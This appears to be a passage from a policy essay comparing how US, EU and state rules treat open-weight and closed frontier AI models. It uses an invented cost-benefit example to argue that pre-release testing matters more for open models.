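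An example with invented figures shows why irreversibility matters. A model is worth 3 million dollars a month to society. There is a 2 per cent chance that it has a hidden ability that would cause a billion dollars of damage, spread evenly over five years. A three-month test would have a 75 per cent chance of finding the ability if it exists. Waiting for the test would cost 9 million dollars in lost benefits.

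If the developer plans to publish the weights, waiting prevents 15 million dollars of expected damage (2 per cent × 75 per cent × 1 billion). Withholding the model after a bad result would forgo about 2.6 million dollars of expected benefits. The net benefit is therefore about 12.4 million dollars, which is still more than the 9 million that waiting costs.

If the developer keeps the weights and sells access instead, it can release the model at once, run the test while the model is in use, and withdraw the model if the result is bad. Waiting would then not be worth 9 million dollars, because it would prevent only the damage from the first three months, which is 750,000 dollars, or one-twentieth of the total.

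The same test can therefore justify delaying the release of an open model but not a closed one. Withdrawing a closed model also comes too late if the harm happens all at once. But on average, openness strengthens the case for testing before release and weakens the case for duties after it.

### Exemption or equal treatment

The White House's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), which is close to a blanket exemption for them. This protects volunteer developers, but it also excuses Google and Nvidia from review before release, the one duty that nobody can perform later. A company could also avoid review by publishing its weights.

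A government can encourage open models without exempting them from the rules. Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Free testing would also encourage open models.

The EU exempts open-source providers from a few duties, but only if their models do not pose systemic risk. These providers need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if based outside the EU, appoint a European representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides much of the transparency that the documentation would, but reveals little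 about the training data.

To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model without payment. A licence that bans commercial use or requires very large users to buy a separate licence does not qualify, but the Commission allows narrow restrictions for safety. In a volunteer project with many contributors, the coordinator usually counts as the provider.

The state laws treat open and closed developers alike. The table compares how the three approaches apply to developers that publish their weights under a free licence. The middle developer resembles Z.ai, with the revenue and estimated compute given earlier.

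| Developer | Blanket exemption | EU exemption | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer project: 10^24 operations, no revenue | No duties | Copyright policy and training-data summary | No duties |
| Funded company: 1.2 × 10^25 operations, $43 million of revenue | No duties | All systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| Large company: 2 × 10^26 operations, $40 billion of revenue | No duties | All systemic-risk duties | All duties of a large developer |

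The EU's approach is the most convincing of the three because its exemption covers paperwork that openness partly replaces, and ends where the risk becomes serious. Its weakness is the compute threshold. A volunteer project that passed 10^25 operations would lose the exemption and also have to evaluate its model, report incidents and secure the model, even if it had no money. Equal treatment in the American states avoids this problem because it relies on a revenue threshold, but it does not cover the middle developer at all.

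Lawmakers could soften the change by borrowing from another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. It largely excludes non-commercial open-source software and has a lighter regime for certain "open-source software stewards". A similar category for frontier models could cover non-profit projects. They would submit their models for a publicly funded test before release, publish a short report and pass on any incidents they heard about. A company as rich as Google would not qualify, even if it released its models under a permissive licence.

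The Manhattan Institute would go further and require large developers to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule if they want protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. These releases would give universities and start-ups models that they could not afford to train. But a fixed schedule would put pressure on evaluators to approve each release, so the law would have to let a developer miss a date without losing its protection.
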